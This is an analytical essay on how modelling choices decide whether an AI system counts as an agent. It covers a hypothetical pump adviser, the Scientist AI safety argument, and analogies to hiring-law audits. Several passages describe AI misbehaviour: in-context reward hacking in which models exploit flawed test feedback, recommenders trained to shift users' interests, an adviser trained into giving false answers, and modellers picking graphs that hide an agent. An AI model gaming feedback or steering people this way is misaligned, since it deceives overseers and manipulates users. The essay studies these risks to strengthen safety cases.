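A developer could describe a pump adviser in the same way. For each answer the system could display, one module predicts how likely the supply is to hold, and another displays the answer with the highest prediction. The developer could truthfully say that the first module aims only at accuracy and the second only at a high number. Yet if the operator began doing the opposite of the advice, and engineers retrained the first module on the new records, the system would start naming the healthy pump. A developer could get the desired verdict of "no agent with respect to the supply" by adding detail as well as by removing it.

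Detail can lower the goal-directedness score too. Suppose a larger waterworks has four pumps, two in each of two buildings, and one of the four is faulty. The adviser always names a pump in the right building but picks between the two at random, and the operator always obeys. In a graph that records individual pumps, the adviser's score for the supply is

0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.5 ln(1/6) + ln 4 ≈ 0.14,

out of a maximum of 1.39. The score is low partly because the goal hypothesis expects mistakes to be spread evenly over the three healthy pumps, and this adviser's mistakes all fall in the right building. In a graph that records only the building for the fault and the answer, the adviser always picks the better option and gets the maximum score of 0.69. The two graphs predict the same chance that the supply holds unless an experimenter chooses both the faulty pump and the answer. The detailed graph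 makes the adviser look barely goal-directed, while the coarse one shows that it does as well as possible with what it knows.

### When the modeller may use any mapping

An engineer at the plant would recognise the coarse variables used so far. Researchers who study the insides of neural networks have a harder task, because a network's internal activations are unlabelled. They use causal abstraction to test whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. They choose an *alignment map*, a reversible function that converts the activations into new quantities, some of which stand for the algorithm's variables. They then run the network on one input, replace some of these quantities with their values from another input, and check whether the output matches the algorithm's output under the same replacement.

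Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this test is trivial if the researcher may use any alignment map, because almost any algorithm for a task then fits almost any network that performs the task. The theorem assumes that the possible inputs can be listed, that each layer retains enough information to tell them apart, and that activations in each layer can produce every possible output. The network must also have room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

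Their experiments suggest that such maps are not hard to find. In one task, a sentence introduces two people and says that one of them gave something to somebody, and a language model has to name the recipient. The proposed algorithm first works out the order in which the names appear. The researchers tested it on models from the Pythia family, the two smallest of which never learned the task. With a sufficiently complex map, the algorithm perfectly fitted models of every size, even those with random weights. A random network has not learned to identify recipients, so much of the computation must have taken place in the map.

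Allowing only linear maps avoids this result. In the same experiment, linear maps came close to a perfect fit only when the model was fully trained. But the restriction needs justification, since networks may not store all their information linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes a similar dispute in neuroscience, where some researchers consider linear maps between brain activity and computational models too permissive and others consider them too restrictive. *Parasite Features* (2026) finds that even linear maps can combine causally unrelated features into an imitation of the variable the researcher was looking for. In one example, the gender of a sentence's subject appears to control whether the verb is singular or plural.

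The theorem matters for a safety case that relies on evidence from inside the system. Two algorithms could explain the pump adviser. One names the pump that the sensors indicate, while the other works out which answer would keep the water running and gives it. As long as the operator usually follows the advice, they give identical answers. If the adviser is a neural network that meets the theorem's conditions, an unrestricted map can make either algorithm fit it perfectly, so a developer who reports a perfect fit for the first algorithm has given no reason to reject the second.

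The theorem concerns alternative explanations of the same outputs, not goals, so it does not show that any agency verdict fits any system. It also proves only that a suitable map exists, which Sutter and colleagues compare to extreme overfitting. When they fitted a map using one set of names and tested it on another, it failed. They conclude that how well a map works on new cases should be a crucial part of judging it.

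The two explanations of the adviser also predict different answers if its input includes the operating manual and a new manual tells the operator to repair the pump that the adviser did not name. The answers on the display then show which explanation fits, and those answers do not depend on how the adviser's activations are mapped.

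## Where the analysis stops in time: one answer, one deployment or one training run

An experimenter learns something from rewriting the operating manual only if the adviser reads it. A simpler adviser might see only the sensors, and engineers might fix its weights, the numbers that determine a neural network's answers, after training. That adviser will give the same answers whatever the operator does with them, so the adaptation test finds no agent. If the experimenter changes the operator's rule and then repeats the training, the test may find one. The result depends on how much of the adviser's history the modeller includes, which could be a single answer, a whole deployment, the training before it, or several rounds of both.

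### A frozen policy and the training that produced it

Kenton and colleagues apply their point about the thermostat and its designers to reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and training strengthens the ones that earn reward. The training process is an agent, because training in a changed environment would produce a different policy, but the finished policy generally is not an agent. They consider it an important insight that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them, though they admit that having to consider this process may seem inconvenient.

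Two hypothetical pump advisers both see a sensor reading that points to the faulty pump 90% of the time. Engineers train the *label-trained* adviser on inspectors' records of past faults and score it on how often it agrees with the inspectors. They train the *outcome-trained* adviser by letting it advise an operator and scoring it on how often the water supply holds. The table gives the training score for each possible answer.

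| Follow-rate | Pump the adviser names | Score of the label-trained adviser | Score of the outcome-trained adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | The one the reading points to | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 0.95 | The other one | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| 0.05 | The one the reading points to | 0.90 | 0.14 |
| 0.05 | The other one | 0.10 | 0.86 |

At a follow-rate of 0.95, both advisers learn to name the pump that the reading points to, and both have a goal-directedness score of 0.37 for the supply. Their answers are identical, so nobody could tell the advisers apart by reading what they said, however many answers there were.

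Suppose the follow-rate drops to 0.05. If the engineers leave the advisers alone, both keep giving the same answers and the supply holds 14% of the time. If the engineers retrain them, the label-trained adviser learns the same answers again, because the inspectors' records don't depend on the operator. The outcome-trained adviser switches its answer to the other pump, and the supply holds 86% of the time. If we count training as part of each adviser, only the outcome-trained one is an agent with respect to the supply.

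The label-trained adviser does adapt to the inspectors' records, though. If the inspectors began recording the healthy pump by mistake, retraining would teach the adviser to name the healthy pump. Its training process is therefore an agent with respect to agreement with the inspectors. A developer who includes training in the analysis can't truthfully say that this adviser "is not an agent" without adding "with respect to the water supply".

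The developer may reply that the waterworks deploys a policy, not a training process. The reply has some merit, because a frozen adviser that receives only sensor readings can't find a new way around a new operator. The negative verdict is therefore informative as long as nobody retrains the adviser, but it doesn't show that training never selected the adviser's answers for their effects.

For example, suppose the outcome-trained adviser also receives the time of day as an input, and that the pump labels used on the night shift were swapped during its training. Operators who tried to follow its advice at night repaired the wrong pump, so it learned to name the probably faulty pump by day and the probably healthy one at night. The engineers then freeze it. Changing the operator's rule no longer changes its answers, so it doesn't count as an agent under the adaptation test. Yet its answers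 at night are still probably false, because false answers kept the water running during training. If the labels are corrected, the water will stay on at night only 14% of the time.

### Frozen weights that still adapt

A system's policy can still change when its weights are frozen. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* distinguishes systems that adapt by changing their parameters from systems that adapt to context. It puts a robotic gripper that learns from failed grasps in the first group and language models in the second, because language models adjust their responses to the conversation so far without changing their parameters. So what Kenton and colleagues say about trained policies holds for an adviser that sees only the sensors, but not for every system with fixed weights.

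A pump adviser built on a language model might see its earlier answers and their results in its prompt. After several failed repairs, it could start naming the healthy pump. Like the adviser that kept a record of past repairs, it follows a fixed rule if the modeller analyses one answer at a time, but adapts to the operator over a whole deployment.

Researchers have observed a harmful form of this adaptation called *in-context reward hacking*, in which a language model repeatedly revises its work in response to feedback and learns to exploit flaws in that feedback, without any update to its parameters. *COBALT* (2026), which proposes a method for training models to write code over several rounds, attributes the idea to work by Pan, McKee-Reid and others in 2024. Its experiments gave models incorrect test cases as feedback on their programs. The models could change only their code, not the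 tests, but even the latest ones showed a considerable number of these behaviours. Adding faulty feedback to the training data reduced some of them but did not eliminate the problem.

An evaluation that ends after one program would miss this behaviour, because it develops over successive rounds. The experiments show that a developer can't infer a fixed policy from fixed weights. They concern code and test results, so they don't show that a model would exploit an operator in the same way.

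### Answers that come back as data

An adviser's answers can also change the data it receives later. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, call this *auto-induced distributional shift* and point out that it is sometimes desirable. A collision alarm that works well makes drivers brake, so the collisions it predicts don't happen. They also describe a dangerous case from medicine, in which a model gave asthma patients a low risk from pneumonia because hospitals had been treating them more aggressively. Doctors who relied on the model and gave these patients less treatment would have removed the cause of the low risk.

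Feedback of this kind can make even a label-trained adviser respond to the operator. Suppose the waterworks stops paying inspectors and instead lists as faulty whichever pump the operator repaired. Engineers retrain the adviser on the latest log every quarter, and it learns to name the pump that the log usually lists after each reading. The operator follows the adviser's advice 95% of the time in the first quarter and 5% of the time from then on.

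| Quarter | Pump the adviser names | Pump the operator usually repairs, and the log records as faulty | Probability that the supply holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The one the reading points to | The one the reading points to | 0.86 |
| 2 | The one the reading points to | The other one | 0.14 |
| 3 | The other one | The one the reading points to | 0.86 |
| 4 | The one the reading points to | The other one | 0.14 |

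Within each quarter, the adviser follows a fixed rule that it learned from a fixed set of labels. Over the year, its answers swing back and forth because of how the operator reacts to them. A modeller who analysed only one training run would miss this feedback.

But the swings don't make the adviser an agent with respect to the water supply. The log records which pump the operator repaired but not whether the repair worked, so the adviser would alternate in the same way even if repairs had no effect on the water. It isn't successfully pursuing agreement with the log either, because its answers match the new entries only 5% of the time from the second quarter onwards. Feedback alone gives an adviser influence over its future training data, but that influence becomes goal-directed only if something favours the advisers that use it well.

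### When selection favours the advisers that change the world

Krueger and colleagues built small experiments to find out when this happens. In their terms, an incentive is *present* if some behaviour would improve a program's performance, and *hidden* if the program would not learn the behaviour even with unlimited capacity and training. An incentive can therefore exist without visible effect until somebody changes how the program learns.

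In one experiment, a program repeatedly guesses two random numbers that each average zero, so its best guess for both is zero. But if it guesses more than 0.5 for one of them, the other number stops varying in the next round, making it trivial to predict. A guess just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error in the current round but reduces the next round's by the other number's entire variance. The researchers wanted the program to predict the numbers accurately without influencing them.

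The other experiment is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a program plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its reward by half a point now and raises it by a full point in the next round. The researchers set the program to maximize only its present reward, so it was supposed to defect every time.

With ordinary training, programs almost always behaved as intended in both experiments. The researchers then added *population-based training*, which runs many learners in parallel, periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of learners from the best fifth, and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. The performance measure stayed the same, but programs now often distorted the numbers or cooperated with their future selves. This happened more with larger populations and shorter intervals between replacements.

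They identify two likely reasons. When selection happens only once every several rounds, it rewards a learner for benefits that arrive after the round in which it earned them. Selection can also favor cooperation because of a correlation between rounds, since a learner that is cooperating now probably cooperated in the last round too and is collecting the reward for it. This correlation can matter even without a population of learners. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from a program's own experience, cooperated about 80–90% of the time in three of five runs even though it was supposed to ignore the future.

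The researchers also simulated a news recommender. A small neural network predicted which type of article each user would click and put that type at the top of the page. Seeing a type of article increased a user's interest in it, and how often users came back depended on how much the top article interested them. Over 20 trials with 20 learners each, population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner. It also changed the users' interests and the mix of users faster, and changed users' interests more overall. Among recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, those with population-based training had changed their users more than equally accurate ones without it. Below 60% accuracy, they had changed their users less.

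Krueger and colleagues deliberately built the shift into this simulation, so it isn't evidence of how much real recommenders change people. It is useful for comparing training methods. Both kinds of recommender had the same measure of success, so a developer who inspected only that measure, or tested the system under ordinary training, would have had no warning. Krueger and colleagues conclude that the learning algorithm helps determine how a system pursues the ends its performance measure specifies.

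Another remedy tested, *context swapping*, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. A learner that accepts a worse result now to change its environment then leaves the benefit to the next learner. This brought the unwanted behaviour close to its original level in both small experiments, although programs in one setup with ten learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It did not work well in the recommender simulation.

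The engineers could create the same incentive by accident. Suppose they run several advisers, each in its own plant, and keep the one whose answers most often match the repair log kept while it was in use. The operators find pump 2 hard to reach, so they follow the advice 98% of the time when it names pump 1 and 92% when it names pump 2. An adviser that relies on the sensors matches the log 95% of the time, while one that always says "pump 1" matches it 98% of the time. The engineers therefore keep the second adviser, and the supply holds 50% of the time instead of 86%.

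If pump 1 became harder to reach than pump 2, the same procedure would select an adviser that always says "pump 2". The selection process adapts to how answers affect repairs, so it is an agent with respect to how well the answers agree with the log. The engineers only chose the adviser that seemed most accurate, and nobody rewarded any adviser for influencing the operator.

### The Scientist AI argument

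Bengio and colleagues try to exclude this kind of selection from the start. Their published safety argument for the Scientist AI Predictor is a detailed case that the system is not an agent. It depends on both how engineers train the system and what the system outputs.

The Predictor estimates the probability that a statement is true. Its training data separate direct observations from claims, so a forum post appears as "somebody wrote X" rather than "X". Training penalises the Predictor only for departing from the *Bayesian posterior*, the probabilities that result from starting with a broad set of hypotheses and updating them on a fixed dataset.

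The central requirement is *consequence-invariance*, which informally means that no part of training may reward, penalise, rank or select a Predictor because of the actual, hypothetical or desirable effects of its answers. This also forbids choosing between saved versions of the Predictor by their errors after deployment, which is the mistake the waterworks engineers made. The Predictor may still learn to answer questions about consequences, including those of its own answers.

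One of the paper's examples shows how the formal definition relies on symmetry. A marker moves along a line, one step left or right at a time. The Predictor announces the probability that the next step will go right, and any announcement between 0.25 and 0.75 becomes the true probability. Every such announcement is accurate, so requiring accuracy can't prevent the Predictor from steering the marker. It could bring the marker to +10 by announcing 0.75 whenever the marker is to the left of +10 and 0.25 whenever it is to the right.

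Before anyone deploys the Predictor, nothing distinguishes left from right except the name. A consequence-invariant Predictor must therefore make mirror-image predictions in mirror-image situations. If it announces 0.75 at −3, it must announce 0.25 at +3. The Predictor that steers towards +10 announces 0.75 in both places, so it violates the condition. A Predictor that always pulls the marker towards 0 satisfies it, because 0 is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their condition allows this, and add that the protection it gives depends on how many such symmetries the world has.

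They require the training process to be symmetric, but not every Predictor it produces, since an imperfectly trained Predictor may make lopsided errors. They also acknowledge that this requirement is hard to test or certify from a system's outputs. A reviewer would have to examine the training procedure, just as one can tell the two pump advisers apart only by looking at the training signal or running a retraining experiment.

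Even if training doesn't reward steering, it might still produce a dangerous Predictor by chance. The main theorem limits the probability of this:

```
P(the Predictor is dangerous)  ≤  C × R

R  the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any level
   of training loss, before training begins
C  the largest factor by which training increases that share
   at any level of loss
```

A Predictor is dangerous here if releasing its answers, with safeguards in place, would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a chosen limit, compared with releasing no answers. If, at each level of loss, one in a million Predictors were dangerous, and training multiplied this share by at most 1,000, the probability that training produced a dangerous one would be at most one in a thousand.

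The theorem follows in a few lines from the definitions, so the case depends on whether R and C are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. They imagine a chatbot that harms 100 users over 100 turns each, while the Predictor wrongly approves every turn. If each error had an independent probability of 1%, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They stress that the theorem doesn't assume independence, which matters because a single misconception about which remarks are harmful could cause thousands of errors at once. They accept that the argument weakens if dangerous errors barely affect training loss.

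For C, the argument is that training has no signal that points towards dangerous Predictors, so it could favour them only by accident. This argument relies on consequence-invariance. In practice, neither C nor R can be computed directly. Experiments could show that a proposed value of R is too small, by finding many dangerous Predictors with similar losses, but they couldn't show on their own that it is large enough.

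The paper also has a weaker result that does not need the assumption about C. With enough computation, the Predictor approaches the Bayesian posterior, and deploying it is then as safe as deploying the posterior would be. This result still assumes that the safeguards would be adequate if the posterior supplied the risk estimates. It does not cover Predictors that stop short of the limit, as all real ones do.

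### What the Predictor leaves to the scaffold

Bengio and colleagues assign every choice about outputs to a *scaffold*, program code that queries the Predictor and selects which outputs to release. One part of the scaffold, a guardrail, uses the Predictor to estimate how much an answer would raise the log-odds of harm compared with giving no answer, and withholds the answer if the increase reaches a threshold. The scaffold therefore selects outputs for their effects. Bengio and colleagues permit this on condition that the criteria are explicit and people can audit them.

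This division is also how they handle *performative prediction*, in which a forecast changes what it forecasts. They treat releasing an answer as an intervention. The Predictor estimates what would happen if the scaffold released a given answer, which has a definite probability even when several answers would each come true if released. For the founder whose investors read the oracle's reply, the Predictor would identify which answers would come true, and the scaffold would choose among them, for instance the one with the lowest predicted risk of harm. If no answer would come true, the scaffold can release one that comes close.

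The reply is convincing as a defence of the Predictor, because the scaffold now picks the founder's future instead. Whoever wrote the criterion has decided what the system favours. But the founder deals only with the Predictor and scaffold together, and a verdict that the Predictor is not an agent does not apply to that combination.

The Predictor also keeps no memory between queries, which limits the kind of adaptation language models show during a conversation. But when the scaffold queries the Predictor about harm, it may supply a history of earlier queries. An analysis of a whole deployment would have to include that history.

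The paper also does not cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes caused by too little data or computation, adversarial queries, or interactions among several Predictors. It measures danger by the posterior's own estimates, so the guardrail may miss a hazard that the dataset does not reveal. It also assumes that nobody has constructed the dataset or the starting hypotheses to steer later events. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the announcement by LawZero, the nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not as an absolute guarantee.

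### From one training run to the next

Bengio and colleagues address the worry that a predictor might learn to make the world easier to predict. They reply that the dataset is fixed during a training run, so a Predictor gains nothing in that run by changing the world. The results of its answers don't enter the run's data or affect which version the developers keep. If somebody later observes those results, the observations may be added to a larger dataset for a later run, like any others.

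This is a good answer for a single run. It rules out how the outcome-trained pump adviser came to pursue the supply. It also rules out both mechanisms that Krueger and colleagues identified, since each requires a learner's behaviour to affect the data or rewards later used to train it.

The situation is less clear over a series of training runs, because in the paper's causal models a Predictor's answers cannot influence its own dataset but can influence later ones. Once an earlier Predictor's effects are in the data, they count as part of the past for the next run, so the symmetry condition, which covers only the future, does not apply to them.

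That need not be harmful. A Predictor that learns from records of earlier deployments finds out how people react to its predictions, but this knowledge doesn't make it prefer one reaction over another. Separating claims from facts should also help. The pump adviser swung back and forth because it treated the repair log as fact. The proposed Predictor would receive an entry as "the operator recorded pump 1 as faulty", and could work out that the entry reflects which pump the operator repaired.

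The Predictor's earlier answers may determine what later training runs can learn. If engineers inspect only the equipment it names, the next dataset will contain few observations that could prove it wrong about the rest. Assuming that the dataset is neutral may therefore be reasonable for the first run but need new justification for each later run.

Selection between runs is a more serious problem. A company might train a Predictor every year with a somewhat different design, and keep whichever design customers liked best. Each run could satisfy consequence-invariance even though the company was selecting Predictors for their effects on customers. Bengio and colleagues clearly mean to exclude this, because their description of consequence-invariant training also rules out letting deployment outcomes shape the selection of future Predictors. But their theorem describes one training process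 on one dataset, so it can't show that a company has followed this rule from year to year.

It is hard to say how much such selection would matter. In the experiments of Krueger and colleagues, steering was more common with large populations and frequent replacement, whereas a company may compare only a few designs a year. But a company that studies its customers' reactions gets far more information from each comparison than an algorithm that receives one number, and it would be under commercial pressure to use that information.

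The bound grows with the number of runs. If each run has at most a one in a thousand chance of producing a dangerous Predictor, the chance that at least one of 20 runs does is at most 2%. Even this figure requires the assumptions about C and R to hold in every run, including runs that use data influenced by earlier Predictors.

### Responses from outside

*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a LessWrong post, criticises an earlier version of the proposal. One objection is that a Predictor asked how to cure cancer might describe steps that include building an agent to do it. The guardrail is meant to catch such answers, provided the Predictor recognises the danger. The objection concerns what people do with an honest answer, so it could hold even if the Predictor had no goals.

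The post's other main objection is that nobody can identify the correct causal model from passive data without making causal assumptions or taking actions. A system that never acts would therefore be a poor scientist, and developers whose systems run experiments would stay ahead. A commenter replied that useful causal assumptions, such as that causes generally precede effects, are easy to find, and that an AI can also learn from the causal language people use. The critic answered that this would produce an index of human knowledge rather than a scientist.

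Bengio and colleagues allow the wider system to search databases, run code and gather information, as long as the scaffold controls these operations. If a learned component chooses them, its success should be measured by whether it improves the Predictor's accuracy, not by whether it brings about some effect in the world. They say that training the Predictor on the results of its own interactions would fall outside the argument and bring back the pressure they are trying to remove. If the critic is right that good science requires this kind of training, competition would push developers to adopt it, and the safety argument would no longer apply.

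Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for a podcast, writes that until recently the biggest practical objection to Scientist AI was that the world wants agents and it isn't one. In the 80,000 Hours transcript, Bengio says the design rests on a non-agentic predictor that does not learn by reinforcement. According to Wiblin, Bengio now believes the same predictor can become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees, while critics doubt the approach would be so solid in practice and expect it to arrive too late. Such an agent would act, observe the result and act again, so a judgment about whether the predictor is agentic during one query would not cover that sequence.

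## Do people choose the models that suit them?

The works on agency described so far contain many models that would hide an agent, but no documented case of a developer or auditor choosing variables to get a non-agency verdict. The recommender that Everitt and colleagues judged safe comes closest, but Kenton and colleagues, who criticised its graph, did not suggest that anyone had wanted the result. This absence is weak evidence either way, because the tests are only a few years old and a safety case would not show the graphs a modeller had discarded.

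Other fields offer evidence by analogy. Statisticians decide which variables to include in an analysis, employers decide whether a law covers their hiring software, and government agencies decide whether their systems are high-risk. None of these decisions involve testing for agency, and some resemble a safety case more than others do.

### How many models a modeller needs

Suppose a pump adviser does adjust its answers to protect the water supply, and a modeller can draw 20 defensible graphs of it. Each graph has a 10% chance of wrongly showing no agent, independently of the others. The probability that all 20 show the agent is 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12, so the probability that at least one fails to show it is about 88%.

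A modeller might accept any graph that shows no agent, but check any graph that shows one for mistakes and draw a better version. Each revision could be a real improvement. Under the same assumptions, the chance of having reached a "no agent" result first exceeds one half at the seventh graph. The modeller would honestly say that they had kept improving the model until it was right.

Real graphs are not independent, because whatever makes one miss the agent usually affects others too. For example, every graph that ends at the adviser's answer misses the agent, however much detail it includes about the sensors. To see how much this matters, suppose the 20 graphs fall into equal groups that are independent of each other, and graphs in the same group always agree.

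A reviewer then receives one graph with the verdict "no agent". This example assumes that the reviewer started with even odds on whether the adviser protects the supply, and that every graph of an adviser that does not protect it correctly yields "no agent". If the modeller could pick from 20 independent graphs, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.88) = 0.53 that the adviser is not an agent, where 0.88 is the probability that at least one of the 20 graphs yields "no agent" when the adviser does protect the supply.

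| Independent groups among the 20 graphs | Chance that at least one graph misses an agent | Probability of "not an agent" after the modeller picks a graph |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88% | 53% |
| 10 | 65% | 61% |
| 5 | 41% | 71% |
| 2 | 19% | 84% |
| 1 | 10% | 91% |

The last row also applies to a modeller who chose a single graph before running any test. The reviewer might read the same document in every row, yet their confidence should rise from 50% to 91% in one case and only to 53% in another.

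The 88% figure can also be too low, because it applies to a modeller who tries graphs without knowing how they will come out. A modeller who understands the tests can predict the result. For example, ending the graph at the answer guarantees a goal-directedness score of 0. This modeller only needs reviewers to accept the graph as defensible.

### Analysts with the same data

*Many Analysts, One Data Set* (Silberzahn et al., 2018) measured how far defensible analyses of the same data can differ. Twenty-nine teams, with 61 analysts in total, tested whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin than to players with light skin. The teams' odds ratios ranged from 0.89, or slightly lower odds of a red card for darker-skinned players, to 2.93, or nearly three times the odds, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a statistically significant increase in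 the odds for darker-skinned players, and nine found no significant effect.

The teams used 21 different combinations of covariates, the other variables an analysis takes into account. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *How Researchers Can Find Different Results Using the Same Data*, the teams assessed one another's methods before submitting their final reports, so the differences remained after peer review.

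We can use these figures to calculate the effect of selection without assuming independence. If somebody had commissioned three of the 29 teams at random and published whichever report they liked best, there is a 69% chance that they would have had a report of "no significant effect" to publish. Reporting the results of every defensible analysis, which statisticians call multiverse analysis, would remove that choice.

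The analogy is close in that choosing covariates is much like choosing the variables in a causal graph. But the analysts had no stake in the answer, and their prior beliefs about it did not readily explain why their results differed. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a modeller may have many defensible models to choose from, but it does not provide evidence that people choose the convenient one. It has become a standard reference in discussions of the low credibility of social science, as Auspurg and Brüderl (2021) note in *Has the Credibility of the Social Sciences Been Credibly Destroyed?*, but its results do not suggest that any team was dishonest.

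### Choosing what an audit covers

People with a stake in the answer also have choices to make. Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor check the tools every year for race and sex bias, and to publish a summary. The audit's main figure is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the impact ratio for women is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8. As a rule of thumb, American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but the city's law does not require any particular ratio.

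Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, mention the risk of "discrimination-hacking", in which an auditor chooses the data or models that give better figures. The law leaves some room for this. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), auditors may exclude some historical data, such as particular periods, if they disclose this.

Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men in each half of the year, but 35 of 100 women in the first half and 45 of 100 in the second. The impact ratio for women is 0.70 in the first half, 0.90 in the second and 0.80 over the whole year. An auditor who covers only the second half can report 0.90 and truthfully disclose the dates. The reader learns that half the year is missing, but not that including it would have lowered the ratio.

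Employers can also choose whether to publish at all. *Null Compliance* (2024) collected 386 impact ratios from published New York audits, and only nine were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, and perhaps most, have ratios below 0.8. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit of a tool that the law covered and then declined to post the results. An employer may have a legal reason not to publish, since a low ratio could be used against it in a discrimination case.

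The researchers say their data cannot prove selective publication. They found one employer that had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8, but it may have done so because it stopped using the tool. If clients do withhold bad audits, that is deliberate selection as the first section described it, because they see the result before deciding what to submit. The analogy is looser in that they choose among finished results rather than sets of variables.

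Gaps in the data can have a similar effect even when the employer is hiding nothing, as when applicants leave a form blank. Gerchick and colleagues examined 116 audits and found that many of the tools could fall below 0.8, depending on the race and sex of the applicants whose details were missing.

### When a human's role takes a tool outside the law

The closest analogy to a non-agency claim is the rule for which tools New York's law covers. The law applies to software that "substantially assists or replaces" human discretion. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city takes this to mean that the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way. An employer can therefore avoid the audit by saying that people make the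 decision, much as a developer can say that a system is not an agent because an operator acts on its answers.

*Null Compliance* points out that two employers could use the same model and have different legal duties, depending on how much influence each gives it. The level of detail in the criteria may matter too. An employer might rank applicants by a total mark, with 40% from the software and 60% from an interview. The interview is the heaviest criterion, so the law seems not to cover the tool. If the employer instead lists the interview as separate marks for knowledge, teamwork and motivation, worth 20% each, the software becomes the heaviest criterion and the law applies, even though every applicant's total is the same. Merging the three interview marks into one therefore changes the tool's legal status, just as merging variables can change whether a system is judged to be an agent.

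Few employers publish anything under the law. For the *Null Compliance* study, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to half an hour on each, for the documents that a job seeker should be able to find. They and the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about a tool. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up email, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. Gerchick and colleagues later found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. They cite an industry report that more than 98% of these companies use software to track applicants, although much of it may do nothing that the law covers.

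These numbers are what we would expect if employers were describing their hiring so as to escape the law, but they have other explanations. *Null Compliance* lists seven, including these:

- The employer uses no such tool.
- It has never heard of the law.
- It is still looking for an auditor in what is a new industry.
- It sends its notices by email.
- It has posted the documents somewhere hard to find.

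Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, so an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether an employer has broken the law. The study takes its name from this uncertainty. One employer that replied had stopped using its tools for jobs in New York, so it had changed what it did and not just how it described it.

Some employers may also have sincerely misread the rule. Several posted statements that they do not rely solely on automated tools, but that is not enough to exempt them from the law. One published a full audit but argued in a long disclaimer that the law did not cover its tool. The law firm Fisher Phillips, which advises employers, describes the scope rule as a loophole but says that employers can "properly" consider themselves outside the law if human managers play the predominant role. An employer that follows this advice is not evading the law if its managers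 really do play that role.

A later official review does not show how many employers do. The New York State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement up to June 2025. The city had checked 32 companies and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies. The city had not followed its own formal procedure or consulted its technology office. Timko and Schmidt note in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that all 32 companies had published audits. The review therefore shows how much a superficial check can miss, but it does not test the claims of employers that say the law doesn't apply to them. The city replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance.

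A law can reasonably treat human involvement as important. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) argue that an AI system that only analyses and presents information leaves a regulated firm's responsibility unchanged, because a person makes the final decision. They accept that this person may rubber-stamp the system's suggestions, and say the firm must prevent this through training and its own procedures. In their account, the human decision keeps the firm responsible, whereas in New York a human decision can remove the duty to test the tool. A developer who points to a human operator to support the claim that a system is not an agent is closer to the New York case, since the operator's presence is a reason to ask fewer questions about the system.

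### California's count of high-risk systems

California uses a broader definition. Its law requires a yearly inventory of high-risk automated systems, meaning those that "assist or replace" a person's discretionary decision about matters such as housing, education, health care or criminal justice. A system that assists is covered even if a person makes the final decision. Yet for the first inventory, the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025), 198 of 204 agencies replied and none reported such a system.

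CalMatters (2025), a news organisation that covers the state government, doubted this. The corrections department had reported nothing, although it used an algorithm called COMPAS to score prisoners. The employment department had also reported nothing, although in 2020 it had used fraud scores to pause unemployment benefits for 1.1 million people, about 600,000 of whom had legitimate claims. However, the survey covered only the past year, and the employment department refused to say whether it still used the scores. The state's chief technology officer said that each agency was responsible for interpreting the law and that his department knew only what the agencies reported.

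Victoria Copeland and Stevie Glaberson, two researchers critical of the law, asked to see the data behind the report. They write in *Why California’s AI transparency law for state government use was destined to fail* (2026) that they received a single spreadsheet with "no" beside each agency.

The next report, the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026), listed six systems in use, including COMPAS and the employment department's fraud-detection software. According to KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026), the corrections department had used COMPAS for at least a decade, so it was already using the algorithm when it reported no high-risk systems. Human involvement can't explain why the department changed its answer. Both departments reported their systems even though, according to the inventory, corrections staff can override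 COMPAS and people review all the fraud software's output.

The state attributes the higher count to more thorough questioning, but it says it interviewed only agencies that had reported a high-risk system. It considered, among other things, whether a system's output was simple and led to an immediate decision, or was more complex and fed into a fuller review before anyone acted. Six agencies then withdrew seven systems. Agencies could also add a system after the deadline.

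Most of the withdrawals look sensible. A science museum had turned off the automated features of its camera system, and a health agency's funding portal turned out not to use machine learning or data analytics to decide who was eligible. The transport department gave a more curious explanation, that one of its traffic tools does not "replace or substantially assist" human decisions, although the law says only "assist". Adding "substantially" probably made no difference, because the tool informs general research rather than decisions about individuals. In a closer case, the extra word could have taken a system out of the inventory.

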